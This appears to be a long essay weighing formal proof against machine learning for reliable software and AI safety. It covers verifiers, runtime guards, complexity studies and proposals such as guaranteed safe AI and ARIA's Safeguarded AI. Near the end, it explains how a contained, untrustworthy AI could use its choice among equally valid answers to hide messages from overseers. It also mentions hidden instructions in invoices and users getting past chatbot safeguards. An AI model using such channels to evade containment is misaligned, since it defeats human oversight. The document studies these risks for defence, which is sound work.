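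This guarantee combines a theorem about every small change with a statistical estimate of p. The estimate doesn't depend on which images users send, because the designer chooses the noise, as with the random draws in quicksort. But each answer takes many runs of the network, and the noise makes the network less accurate. The label may also be wrong, since the guarantee covers only its stability.

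### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

If researchers understand how a network reaches its answers, they may be able to prove more about it with less computation. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using single-layer transformers that pick out the largest number in a short list.

One way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. If researchers find that the model gives the most weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output, they can instead compare the weight it gives each number with the weight it gives each smaller one. This takes only a few thousand comparisons, and they can derive a lower limit on accuracy from the results.

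The paper reports preliminary evidence that this kind of understanding shortens proofs. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. No explanation of a network is exact, and a proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation omits. If 100 leftover terms can each shift a score by up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1, although random shifts of that size would typically add up to about 0.1. The paper suggests using arguments about the typical case instead, which would no longer be proofs. It leaves larger models, and the other layers that most transformers contain, to future work. Proofs of this kind about a language model in everyday use remain an open problem.

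### Rounding

Many verifiers treat a network's weights and sums as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Hatfield-Dodds argues that conclusions based on this simplification are "completely irrelevant" to the real system.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that the rounded result depends on how many digits the computer keeps as well as on the order of the sums. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign's output never falls when its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. A proof that relies on the output never falling could therefore hold for the mathematical network but not for the program.

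The organisers of VNN-COMP tightened their rules in 2026 to deal with rounding errors. They now run the network with a fixed version of standard software, and a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it works exactly in that run. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in borderline cases the verdict still depends on the software.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection is weaker when a proof leaves a wide margin. Suppose a proof shows that the correct label's score is always at least 0.5 above the others, and rounding can change each score by at most 0.001. The real lead is then at least 0.498. But somebody has to prove the limit on rounding for the hardware and software in use. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. General software verifiers can analyse a network's actual code, but they do not scale well to large networks.

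### No formula for a pedestrian

Even with faster verifiers and exact arithmetic, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. A car's vision system should report every pedestrian in view, but nobody can write a formula for a pedestrian. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled. However, it covers only small changes to that image's pixel values, and a pedestrian who turns sideways changes many of them by much more than 2/255.

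One reply is that some networks have useful specifications that do not need such concepts. An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can require that the network never advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They can also require that a network predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part give a lower figure when a sensor shows more wear.

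Another reply is to have a second network define the set of images. In one VNN-COMP test, a learned generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier recognises all of them. Six tools settled all 72 problems. This covers a more realistic kind of change than small shifts in brightness, but the proof does not apply to real handwriting that slants in a way the generator never produces.

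### Checking outputs instead of the network

A developer who cannot prove anything about a model can assume it might produce any output, and prove something about the code that receives that output.

The simplest such code restricts the output to a grammar or schema, just as type-constrained generation removes tokens that would lead to a type error. For example, a schema for payments could require a payee from a fixed list and an amount between $0.01 and $500. Every finished record will have this form, whatever the model's weights are. The payee may still be wrong. If the schema has no way to record that an invoice is missing, it may also cause the model to make up a payment.

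For some tasks the model can supply a certificate, extra information that lets a simple program confirm the answer. In his 2026 conference talk *Return of the Theorem*, the programming-language designer Erik Meijer uses Sudoku as an example. Solving a large Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid takes little work. A formal proof is also a certificate, so a proof that passes the check can be relied on even if the model that wrote it is unreliable.

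A certificate may establish less than the user wants. If a model plans a delivery route, a short program can check that the route visits every address and is 40 kilometres long. To confirm that no shorter route exists, the program would also need a proof of that. For many jobs that people give language models, such as summarising a report fairly, nobody knows what a certificate would look like.

### Guards that act while the system runs

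A runtime guard checks each action that a model proposes and blocks any that break a rule. The idea is older than language models. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller runs a machine, and a simple, trusted controller takes over if the machine is about to enter a state from which the simple one couldn't bring it to safety.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. A learned controller outputs a command to accelerate by 2 metres per second every second for the next tenth of a second. The car would travel 2 metres in that time and then need 25.5 metres to stop, a total of 27.5. If the nearest obstacle is 30 metres away, the guard allows this. If it is 27 metres away, the guard brakes instead, and the car still has room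 to stop. The designers prove that after every allowed action, braking can still stop the car before it reaches the obstacle.

Shielded reinforcement learning, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues presented in 2018, applies a similar guard while a model learns by trial and error. The designers write a safety rule and a simplified description of how the surroundings respond to each action. A program uses these to work out which actions leave the model able to keep following the rule, and the guard replaces any other action the model chooses. If the description is right, the model can explore without breaking the rule, even early in training.

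The car's guard depends on its information about obstacles. If that information comes from a learned vision system, and the system misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve an action that hits the pedestrian, even though the proof about braking is still valid.

### Checking an agent's plan before it runs

Meijer proposes checking an agent's whole plan before any of it runs, instead of checking one action at a time. The agent would write its plan as a program in a simple logical language, and a checker would compare the program with formal business rules. He argues that people should treat an agent as guilty until proven innocent, because a harmful action is usually worse than a refused one and the agent can easily produce another plan.

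One of Meijer's examples is a real incident in which a customer persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1. In his system, the business rules would include a minimum price for each model of car. The agent's plan describes a set of possible deals, each with a customer, a car and a price. The checker has to show that the rules allow every deal in the plan. An automatic solver such as Z3 does this by looking for a deal in the plan priced below the minimum. It finds the $1 deal, so the system rejects the plan. If no such deal exists, the plan can run.

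The same method can detect some leaks. If a plan includes a program that records what a user types, the solver searches for any path by which information could travel from the keyboard to the web.

Meijer chose his language partly because it is much less expressive than Lean, which allows automatic checking and lets anyone who knows database queries read the rules. He calls the method "watertight" because the checker does not rely on the model being right. But he acknowledges that somebody has to write the rules, so the specification gap remains. In his design, software also translates the user's request into a formal specification, and a mistake in that translation could let through a plan that does the wrong thing. An agent that has to read a web page before deciding what to do next needs either a plan that covers everything the page might contain or a new plan and a new check after reading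 it. The talk gives no figures on how often the checker would reject useful plans.

### A payment agent with a daily limit

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills but wants to spend no more than $500 a day. The agent cannot make payments itself. It sends each request to a guard, which counts in cents:

```
request(payee, amount):
    if a new day has begun: spent = 0
    if amount > 0 and amount ≤ 50000 − spent:
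        spent = spent + amount
        pay(payee, amount)
    else: refuse
```

The proof uses an invariant, like the proof of binary search. Here it is that "spent" lies between 0 and 50,000 and that the day's payments add up to no more than "spent". There are three cases:

1. When a new day begins, there are no payments yet and "spent" is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If the guard approves a request, the amount is at most 50,000 − spent, so the new value of "spent" is at most 50,000. The day's payments rise by the same amount as "spent".
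3. If the guard refuses a request, nothing changes.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of requests, and the day's payments never exceed $500. The proof does not depend on the model, so it remains valid if the company switches to another one, if the model samples an unlikely token, or if a fraudster hides instructions to the agent in an invoice.

The guard must check that the amount is above zero, because otherwise a request to pay −$10,000 would lower "spent" and make room for more payments. It must also finish each request before starting the next. If it handled two $500 requests at once, it could check both against a "spent" of 0. It updates "spent" before it pays, so a crash between the two steps can make the total too high but never too low.

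The proof also assumes that the agent cannot pay without going through the guard, for example by using a saved card number, and cannot change the clock or the value of "spent". It further assumes that the bank charges the exact amount, and only once.

Even if all this holds, the guard does not ensure that the agent pays the right payee or buys the right thing. It would approve a $499 payment to a fraudster. It would also approve $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after, or $500 every day for a year, a total of $182,500. The company could have the guard also check that each payment matches an approved order, but somebody would still have to decide which orders to approve.

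### What a guard can and cannot enforce

A guard can enforce a rule if it can determine from its inputs whether the next action would break the rule, and if it always has a safe alternative. A guard on payments can refuse the payment. Refusing a command doesn't make a fast-moving car safe, so the car's guard must act while there is still room to brake.

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that works by stopping a program can enforce only rules whose violations happen at a definite point. "Never spend more than $500 in a day" is such a rule. "Pay the rent eventually" is not, because the agent might always pay later. The company could replace it with "pay the rent by the first of the month", but blocking actions would not get the rent paid, so the monitor would need a way to pay it itself.

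Guards can also make a system less useful. The payment guard would block an urgent repair bill of $620, and it would block a $30 one after $480 of other payments that day. A guard that blocked every request would satisfy the same theorem. The proof therefore doesn't show how many legitimate actions a guard blocks, and developers have to measure that separately.

The company could add a learned fraud detector. The guard can then provably block every payment that the detector flags. The amount of fraud this prevents still has to be estimated statistically, and it may change when fraudsters change their methods. If the detector misses a fraudulent payment, the daily limit still keeps that day's loss to $500.

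## How growing complexity affects proof and learning

The guard on the payment agent fits in a few lines, but many products contain millions. Growing complexity could support either forecast. As a program does more, tests can reach less of its behaviour, which is an argument for proof. It also has to handle more cases, and writing a rule for each one gets harder, which is an argument for learning.

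### Measures of complexity

The most common measure of complexity is size, usually in lines of source code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026.

The number of possible interactions can grow faster than the software itself, because n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Over the same period, the company went from about 500 repositories (separately stored bodies of code) to over 1,000. That raised the number of pairs that could interact from about 125,000 to about 500,000, though most probably never do.

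Complexity can also mean how much people have to specify. A fast sorting program may be ten times as long as a simple one, but the same short specification covers both. A payroll program may be easy to read line by line and still need a specification with hundreds of pages of rules about tax, leave and overtime.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, made a related distinction in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself, as the overtime rules do. Accidental complexity comes from the way engineers build the software, such as releasing memory by hand, and better tools can remove it. Brooks argued that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. If accidental complexity takes up a share a of the work, removing all of it multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − a), so a tenfold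 gain requires a to be at least 0.9.

In 1974 Meir Lehman and László Belady began to formulate Lehman's laws of software evolution. According to these laws, a program in everyday use has to keep changing and gaining functions, or its users become less satisfied with it. As it changes, it becomes more complex unless somebody works to prevent that, and its quality appears to decline unless somebody keeps adapting it to its surroundings. The laws are generalisations from observed projects, and they apply to E-type programs, which are part of some human activity. A payroll program is one example, and it has to change because tax law and the company change. Lehman exempted S-type programs, which have an exact specification. A sorting program is one example, because the definition of a sorted list stays the same.

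### Why tests cover less of a larger system

Suppose a program has 30 options that users can switch on or off. That gives

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

configurations. Testing each for one second would take 34 years, and with ten more options it would take nearly 35,000.

Testers can find many faults without trying every configuration, because many faults depend on only one or two options. Eight well-chosen configurations cover every combination of settings for every pair of the 30 options. But a fault that appears only when ten particular options have particular settings affects one configuration in 1,024, and eight tests would probably miss it. A proof can cover all the configurations at once by treating the settings as unknowns, just as the proof of binary search covers lists of every length.

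Statistical testing avoids the problem differently, because its margin of error does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Hoeffding's bound for 10,000 randomly drawn cases is the same whether the program has 30 options or 300. Users need more cases only if they want a separate guarantee for each kind of input. A company that handles 100 kinds of request and wants the same margin of error for each needs a million cases. The growing number of configurations therefore favours proof mainly where a low average failure rate is not good enough.

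### Do verified parts make a verified whole?

De Moura argues that most bugs in a large system arise where components meet, and that two components can each pass their tests and still fail together. He holds that proofs about separate components can be combined, so the advantage of proof over testing grows faster than the system does.

Hoare logic has a simple rule of this kind:

from {P} S {Q} and {Q} T {R}, conclude {P} S; T {R}

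Let S be a sorting program and T be binary search. Q is the statement that the list is in order, which the sorter guarantees and binary search requires. The two proofs therefore combine without anyone examining the programs side by side.

The rule applies only to programs that run one after the other, and only to the properties in their specifications. Suppose two components each provably finish within 6 milliseconds when they have a processor to themselves. If they share one processor and both must finish within 10 milliseconds, one may be late. Two components that each stay within a gigabyte of memory can together exhaust a machine with a gigabyte and a half. They can also slow each other down by competing for the processor's cache, even if neither touches the other's data.

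*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) explains that seL4's correctness proof uses a machine model that omits execution time and caches. The proof therefore doesn't rule out timing leaks. A separate analysis of the compiled kernel establishes its longest possible running time.

Deadlock is another failure that separate proofs can miss. Suppose one component moves money from account A to account B while another moves money from B to A. Each locks the account it is taking money from and then tries to lock the other. If both take their first lock at the same moment, each waits forever for the other. A statement {P} S {Q} guarantees Q only if S finishes, so both components still meet their specifications. Designers can prevent the deadlock by making every component lock accounts in the same order, but they have to devise that rule for the system as a whole.

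Specifications can include running time, memory use and the order in which locks are acquired. Combining verified parts would then preserve these properties too, as de Moura claims, but each specification would be larger and would depend more on the other parts.

A shared specification can also be wrong. If both teams misunderstand what a refund is, both proofs may pass even though the combined system pays refunds wrongly. Mistakes in formal work can also go unnoticed for some time. De Moura gives the example of researchers at the National University of Singapore who verified Rabia, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement, and found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two separate tools had not detected.

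The risk of error is greater when specifications are informal. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes a system in which language models summarise the parts of a program in ordinary English, then use the summaries to check the whole program. If a summary leaves out a condition, this method "can amplify rather than correct errors".

### How proofs grow with what they prove

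*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) measured how the length of a proof depends on the size of the statement it proves. The study covered 15,018 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other big Isabelle projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. Within each project, proof length grew with the square of the size of the statement, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long.

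Here the size of a statement is the number of different definitions it uses. Klein and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, caution that the relationship is usually much weaker unless one leaves out definitions the proof never needs, and that the multiplier varied widely between projects. A later study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs found a strong quadratic relationship in only about 50, though the best fits were mostly in software verification.

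*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post about verified operating systems, suggests why larger systems take more work to verify. To prove that code preserves an invariant, one has to consider all the data that can affect it and all the other code that can change that data. Both tend to grow with the system, so the work grows with the product of the two.

The post also works out what engineers could gain by dividing a system. If proving a specification of size S takes work proportional to S², then k separate parts of size S/k take

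k × (S/k)² = S²/k

Dividing the system into ten parts adds some work, because the parts need additional specifications where they meet and somebody has to prove that they fit together. The post therefore calls the argument that division would cut the work to a tenth "vastly over-simplified". Division would also do little for seL4, because nearly everything in that kernel affects everything else.

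On this model, a system that grows tenfold by adding independent parts of the same size needs about ten times as much proof, but one that grows tenfold as a single connected whole needs about a hundred times as much. Proof is therefore much more practical for large systems made of independent parts than for highly connected ones.

AI makes proofs cheaper, but it may not change the quadratic relationship between the size of a statement and the size of its proof. If that relationship holds, making proofs 100 times cheaper would let a team prove a statement ten times as large for the same money. Matichuk and colleagues studied only proofs written before AI models could produce them, so AI-written proofs may grow at a different rate. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests AI-written proofs about Rust systems, gives some idea of how cost rises with difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94 per cent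 of the benchmark's 849 tasks at an average cost of $13.70 each. On a set of 460 tasks without helper lemmas, it completed 87 per cent at an average cost of $52 each.

People also have to read the specifications, however easy the proofs become. Klein and colleagues found that the specification of each seL4 operation grows roughly in proportion to its code. For large specifications, they also recommend proving short, general properties, such as that no program can change data without permission. Proving these properties makes the total proof longer. By 2017 seL4 had over 600,000 lines of proof, three times as many as in 2009, for about 10,000 lines of C. The additions included security properties, new features and support for more hardware.

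### When a model absorbs the complexity

Suppose a delivery company wants to read handwritten addresses. Programmers could write rules for abbreviations, misspellings and different ways of writing a 7, but the rules would interact. "St" means "Street" in some places and "Saint" in others. With 2,000 rules, there are almost 2 million pairs that might conflict. A model trained on labelled photographs of parcels needs no such rules, and developers can handle a new style of handwriting by adding examples of it.

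The essential complexity of addresses is still there, but it is now in the model's weights, where no one can search for every rule about "St" as a programmer can in source code. The model is also harder to correct. If a rule handles one abbreviation wrongly, a programmer can edit it and see which other rules use it. With a model, the developers have to retrain on new examples and then test whether it still handles other addresses correctly, because changing one learned behaviour can change others.

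Having many rules isn't enough to justify a learned model. Tax law fills thousands of pages, but legislators have written its rules down, and taxpayers are entitled to the exact result. A model trained on past tax returns might be right 99 per cent of the time, but somebody would still have to check its answers against the law. Learning has a clearer advantage when people can recognise the right answer but cannot write down how they do it.

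The same difficulty limits proof. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) that "you can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct". The article gives the example of social media services, which must cope with the unpredictable behaviour of millions of users.

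### What AI coding does to volume and quality

AI coding tools let developers produce more code, but their effects on finished software are smaller and harder to measure.

In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set out to double the number of pull requests its engineers merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2. Some of this increase reflected a company-wide trend. When the researchers compared developers' output before and after AI adoption, adjusting for company-wide changes each month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase.

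Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimated increase was 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. The difference fits the idea that accumulated complexity limits what AI tools can do, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, neither figure measures bugs, and the company had also changed how it reviewed code. Pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

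AI-written changes at this company needed no more rounds of review than others of similar size. The evidence elsewhere is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review.

Kleppmann expected proof to become more attractive once AI wrote more code than people could review. This company reached that point but used AI reviewers instead. They can comment on any change without the formal specification that the company would have had to write before using proof.

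Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Those who adopted the full range of AI tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, and their commits (recorded sets of changes) rose by 180 per cent. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because the figure for releases excludes fully autonomous agents, which cannot publish software themselves, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Without those agents, commits rose by 140 per cent.

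Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Brooks's argument suggests a similar result, since writing code faster does not settle what the program should do. The researchers also found more new applications in most of the four online marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications had not risen in any of them. Their data do not cover software that companies build for internal use.

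*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, including Vasilescu, 2025), an earlier study from Carnegie Mellon, looked directly at code complexity. It compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. After adoption, a standard score of how hard code is to understand rose by about 41 per cent, and warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent. The projects using Cursor added three to five times as much code in the first month, but that gain had disappeared after two months. The study's statistical models suggest that the added complexity and warnings helped to slow later work.

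Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when AI models were much weaker, and half had three or fewer contributors. At the company in the 2026 study, gains were still growing nine months after developers adopted AI. Better models may produce less of the accidental complexity that slowed the open-source projects, but the company study did not measure code complexity, so it does not show whether they do.

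Investors expect these problems to create demand for proof. The Indian Express reports that Axiom Math, a year-old company with about 20 employees, raised $200 million in March 2026 to develop AI that verifies code.

### Which parts of a system go which way

Greater complexity favours proof when the number of cases grows but the specification stays short. For example, however many customers and payment methods the delivery company adds, every payment must still leave one account and reach another, and no money may appear or vanish. The case for proof is stronger still if the accounts interact with the rest of the system through a few fixed operations, because the proof then does not have to cover the other code.

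Greater complexity favours machine learning when each new case would make the specification longer but people can still judge the results. Reading addresses is an example, as long as a company can tolerate some mistakes or catch them later.

Much ordinary software is poorly suited to both proof and machine learning. For example, a company can write down its rules for discounts and returns, but if managers change them every few months and each rule may affect several others, the specification and proof would need frequent repair. A learned model might give customers discounts they aren't entitled to. Developers generally handle such code with types, tests and review, and AI now writes more of it. If AI makes specifications and repairs easy enough, proof could spread to this kind of software, but AI agents have so far had most success with stable, published standards.

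Growing complexity can therefore make one part of a system more predictable and another more probabilistic. The delivery company could prove its accounting code correct in the same year that it replaces its address rules with a model. It would then have to consider how the two interact, because if the model misreads an address and the parcel goes missing, the accounting code may correctly pay a refund that should not have been needed. Even with a proof that every refund balances, the company can only estimate how many refunds misread addresses will cause.

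## Whether either approach settles AI safety

A delivery company can accept an estimate of how many refunds its misread addresses will cause, but some harms from AI could be far worse, and an estimate may not be enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as the problem of ensuring that AI systems reliably avoid harmful behaviour, even when they are more intelligent than people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to meet strict safety standards, and they think AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical.

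Predictable software could help in several ways. Developers could prove that an AI system is safe, let it act only through a verifier, use it to build verified tools instead of deploying it directly, or harden the software it runs on and could attack.

### Proving the AI itself safe

The most direct plan is to write down what a safe AI would do and prove that a particular system does it. Part of the appeal is that a formal proof does not become less reliable as it gets longer, whereas each step in an informal argument or an agent's task adds another chance of error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the theory of safe AI, wrote in 2005 that a formal proof of 10,000 steps is as reliable as one of ten, provided the logic is consistent. This reliability would matter most for an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself, because small risks of error would otherwise add up.

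Luke Muehlhauser quoted this remark in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. The essay, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), warns against expecting too much of such proofs and takes its main examples from encryption.

In 1979 Michael Rabin published a method that encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. He proved that anyone who can decrypt such messages can also find the two primes, which seems infeasible when n is large. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting a number the attacker had chosen.

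For example, suppose n is 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, divides by 77, and asks the user to decrypt the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave the same remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The user cannot tell which one the attacker picked. If the user answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. The attacker now knows that n is 7 × 11 and can read every message. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it did not cover an attacker who could ask for decryptions.

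Muehlhauser also described a published security proof, only four pages long, that contained an error nobody had noticed. Proof kernels have since made that kind of mistake much less likely. They do not help with his other worry, that a formal definition of a "friendly" AI might leave out something people care about. He expected friendliness to be harder to specify than security because it involves much more philosophy. MIRI's message was that an AI proved correct might work, but one without a proof definitely would not. The essay gives reasons only for the first half of that claim.

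It also suggests that developers might prove only the top control layer of an AI. Today's language models have no separate control layer, and verifiers cannot handle networks of their size. The physicist Max Tegmark proposes to avoid these problems by extracting what a network has learned. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool turned its method into Python code, and his team then used Dafny to prove that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Users could then run the code instead of the network.

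Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a short specification, and a programmer could have written the code without a network. Nobody has a comparable specification for a model that advises patients or negotiates contracts, so code extracted from one could not be proved correct in the same way. In the same talk, he argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, without at least a quantitative safety bound, as it is to sell drugs without one. But the bounds for drugs come from clinical trials, so his comparison supports requiring good statistics as much as requiring proof.

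### Putting a verifier between the AI and the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in that world model, and produces a proof or a bound that other people can audit. One form of the guarantee is:

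for every world model w in W: Pr_w[harm] ≤ δ

W is a set of world models that might be correct, and δ (delta) is the highest probability of harm that the specification allows.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir that can hold 100 units of water and now holds 80. The world model allows for an inflow of 0 to 30 units over the next day, and the specification forbids an overflow. If the AI proposes to release 5 units, the level could reach 80 + 30 − 5 = 105, so the verifier rejects the plan. If it proposes to release 12, the level can reach at most 98, and the verifier approves. The car guard that always keeps enough room to brake works the same way.

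The range from 0 to 30 gives no probabilities. The paper calls this Knightian uncertainty and recommends making such ranges too wide rather than too narrow. A world model can also contain probabilities. If hydrologists show that the chance of more than 30 units on any day is at most 1 in 100,000, the chance of an overflow in a year is at most 365 in 100,000, or about 0.37 per cent.

The main argument for this approach is that tests can miss serious faults. Dalrymple and colleagues write that OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for having a theory of the system, but engineers can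 calculate the load on a beam much more accurately than anyone can predict how a crowd will react to a message.

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, goes further and argues that people should build checks into the machines through which an AI could act, since an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot do what is provably impossible. In one example, terrorists try to use AI to design and release a deadly virus. Machines that make DNA would not operate without a proof of safety, chips would not run uncertified AI programs, and drones would not fly. An earlier website, Self-Aware Systems' *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), called proof the best available technique for guaranteeing safety.

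Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. A simple inequality shows how much this can matter:

Pr[harm] ≤ δ + q

Here q is the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that affects safety. If δ is 0.37 per cent and q is 1 per cent, the total is at most 1.37 per cent. A proof a hundred times stronger would lower that limit only to about 1.004 per cent. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people put the effort into listing specific threats and working out how to prevent each one.

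He thinks the proof in the DNA example would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Proving that a sequence is harmless to people would require accounting for everything it might do in a human body, and biologists do not yet know what much of the body's own genetic material does. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus may take days or years to cause harm.

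Engineers have not proved even outcomes that are much simpler than AI safety. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal tools to check part of the computer system that guided the Perseverance rover down to Mars. The checks ruled out certain design errors in the computer but did not prove that the rover would land safely.

David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, answered some of these doubts in a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Alignment with Awakening*. He said that people often mistake a world model for a simulator. A model that cannot predict the weather 15 years ahead might still support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. Similarly, an engineer who knows how much energy a closed system contains can rule out any event that needs more, without predicting what each part will do. Dalrymple also argued that good scientific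 theories are simple enough for many thousands of scientists, with AI's help, to check a proof's assumptions, even if the proof is too complicated for anyone to follow.

For biology, he would change what people try to prove. They could verify that an automated factory makes only protective masks, instead of showing that a genetic sequence is harmless. This avoids Hatfield-Dodds's objection, but it also gives up the guarantee about DNA machines. A DNA machine could also have a narrow rule, such as making only sequences on an approved list. Checking a sequence against the list requires no model of the body. But experts would have to judge every sequence on the list, and researchers often need sequences nobody has made before.

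Supporters also say that even if such proofs have been rare, that is weak evidence about the future, because AI is making proofs much easier to produce. This argument holds for the proofs themselves, but it applies less to the world model, which depends on measurements and experiments as well as mathematics.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, ARIA's founding document for the field, states the belief that people will eventually be able to build auditable models of everything physical and social that human flourishing depends on.

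The programme planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the actions of other AI systems in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a non-profit was to receive £18 million to develop the machine learning for it. The agency cancelled that part in late 2025. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Commercial models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

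The programme's purpose also changed. It originally aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Nora Ammann, the programme's director, wrote in its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for modelling and proof, which received the £18 million, and on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple said in the interview that a method for preventing the release of dangerous superintelligence would already have to be ready. He also said that a reported Chinese effort to make advanced chips without foreign machines had ended any realistic prospect of all sides slowing down together.

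These changes show that the plan depended on a political condition that its leaders no longer expect to be met. A gatekeeper may still be technically possible, but nobody has built and tested one at the intended scale. The technical work continues until the end of 2027. In mid-2026, Dalrymple said the tools for world modelling were still almost entirely theory.

Ammann also lists problems that a correct proof would leave open. A regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to think that it concerns the system actually in use. People affected by a specification should have a say in how much risk it accepts. She plans monitors that compare what happens with the world model's predictions. If 35 units of water arrived at the reservoir in a day, the monitor would report that the model was wrong. This reduces the danger from a faulty model if the warning comes early enough for a backup to act.

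### Building verified tools in place of general AI

Another plan is to keep the powerful AI locked away and use only what it makes. Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers use inside a containment vessel. The AI would write software, or train small networks for single tasks, and prove that each product meets its specification.

If many answers would meet the specification, an untrustworthy AI could use its choice among them to cause harm or send a hidden message. Suppose it must find the shortest delivery route and 1,024 routes are equally short. Its choice can carry ten bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the specification adds that ties go to the route that comes first in alphabetical order, only one answer is acceptable, and the AI can only give it or refuse. Dalrymple would therefore limit a contained superintelligence to problems with unique answers. He estimates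 that tasks of this kind produce 5 to 12 per cent of GDP, though he gives no calculation.

With that estimate, Dalrymple largely concedes one of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds is happy to see verified software used wherever it works better, but he expects companies to want learned models for the remaining tasks, and somebody has to deal with the risks of those models. By Dalrymple's own figures, the safest method leaves out at least 88 per cent of the economy. A company that restricted itself to that method could lose business to one that did not.

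Hatfield-Dodds's other objection is that a tool can easily become an agent. Suppose a company releases an AI that only answers questions. A user could write:

```
repeat:
    action = ask("What should this robot do next?")
    carry out action
```

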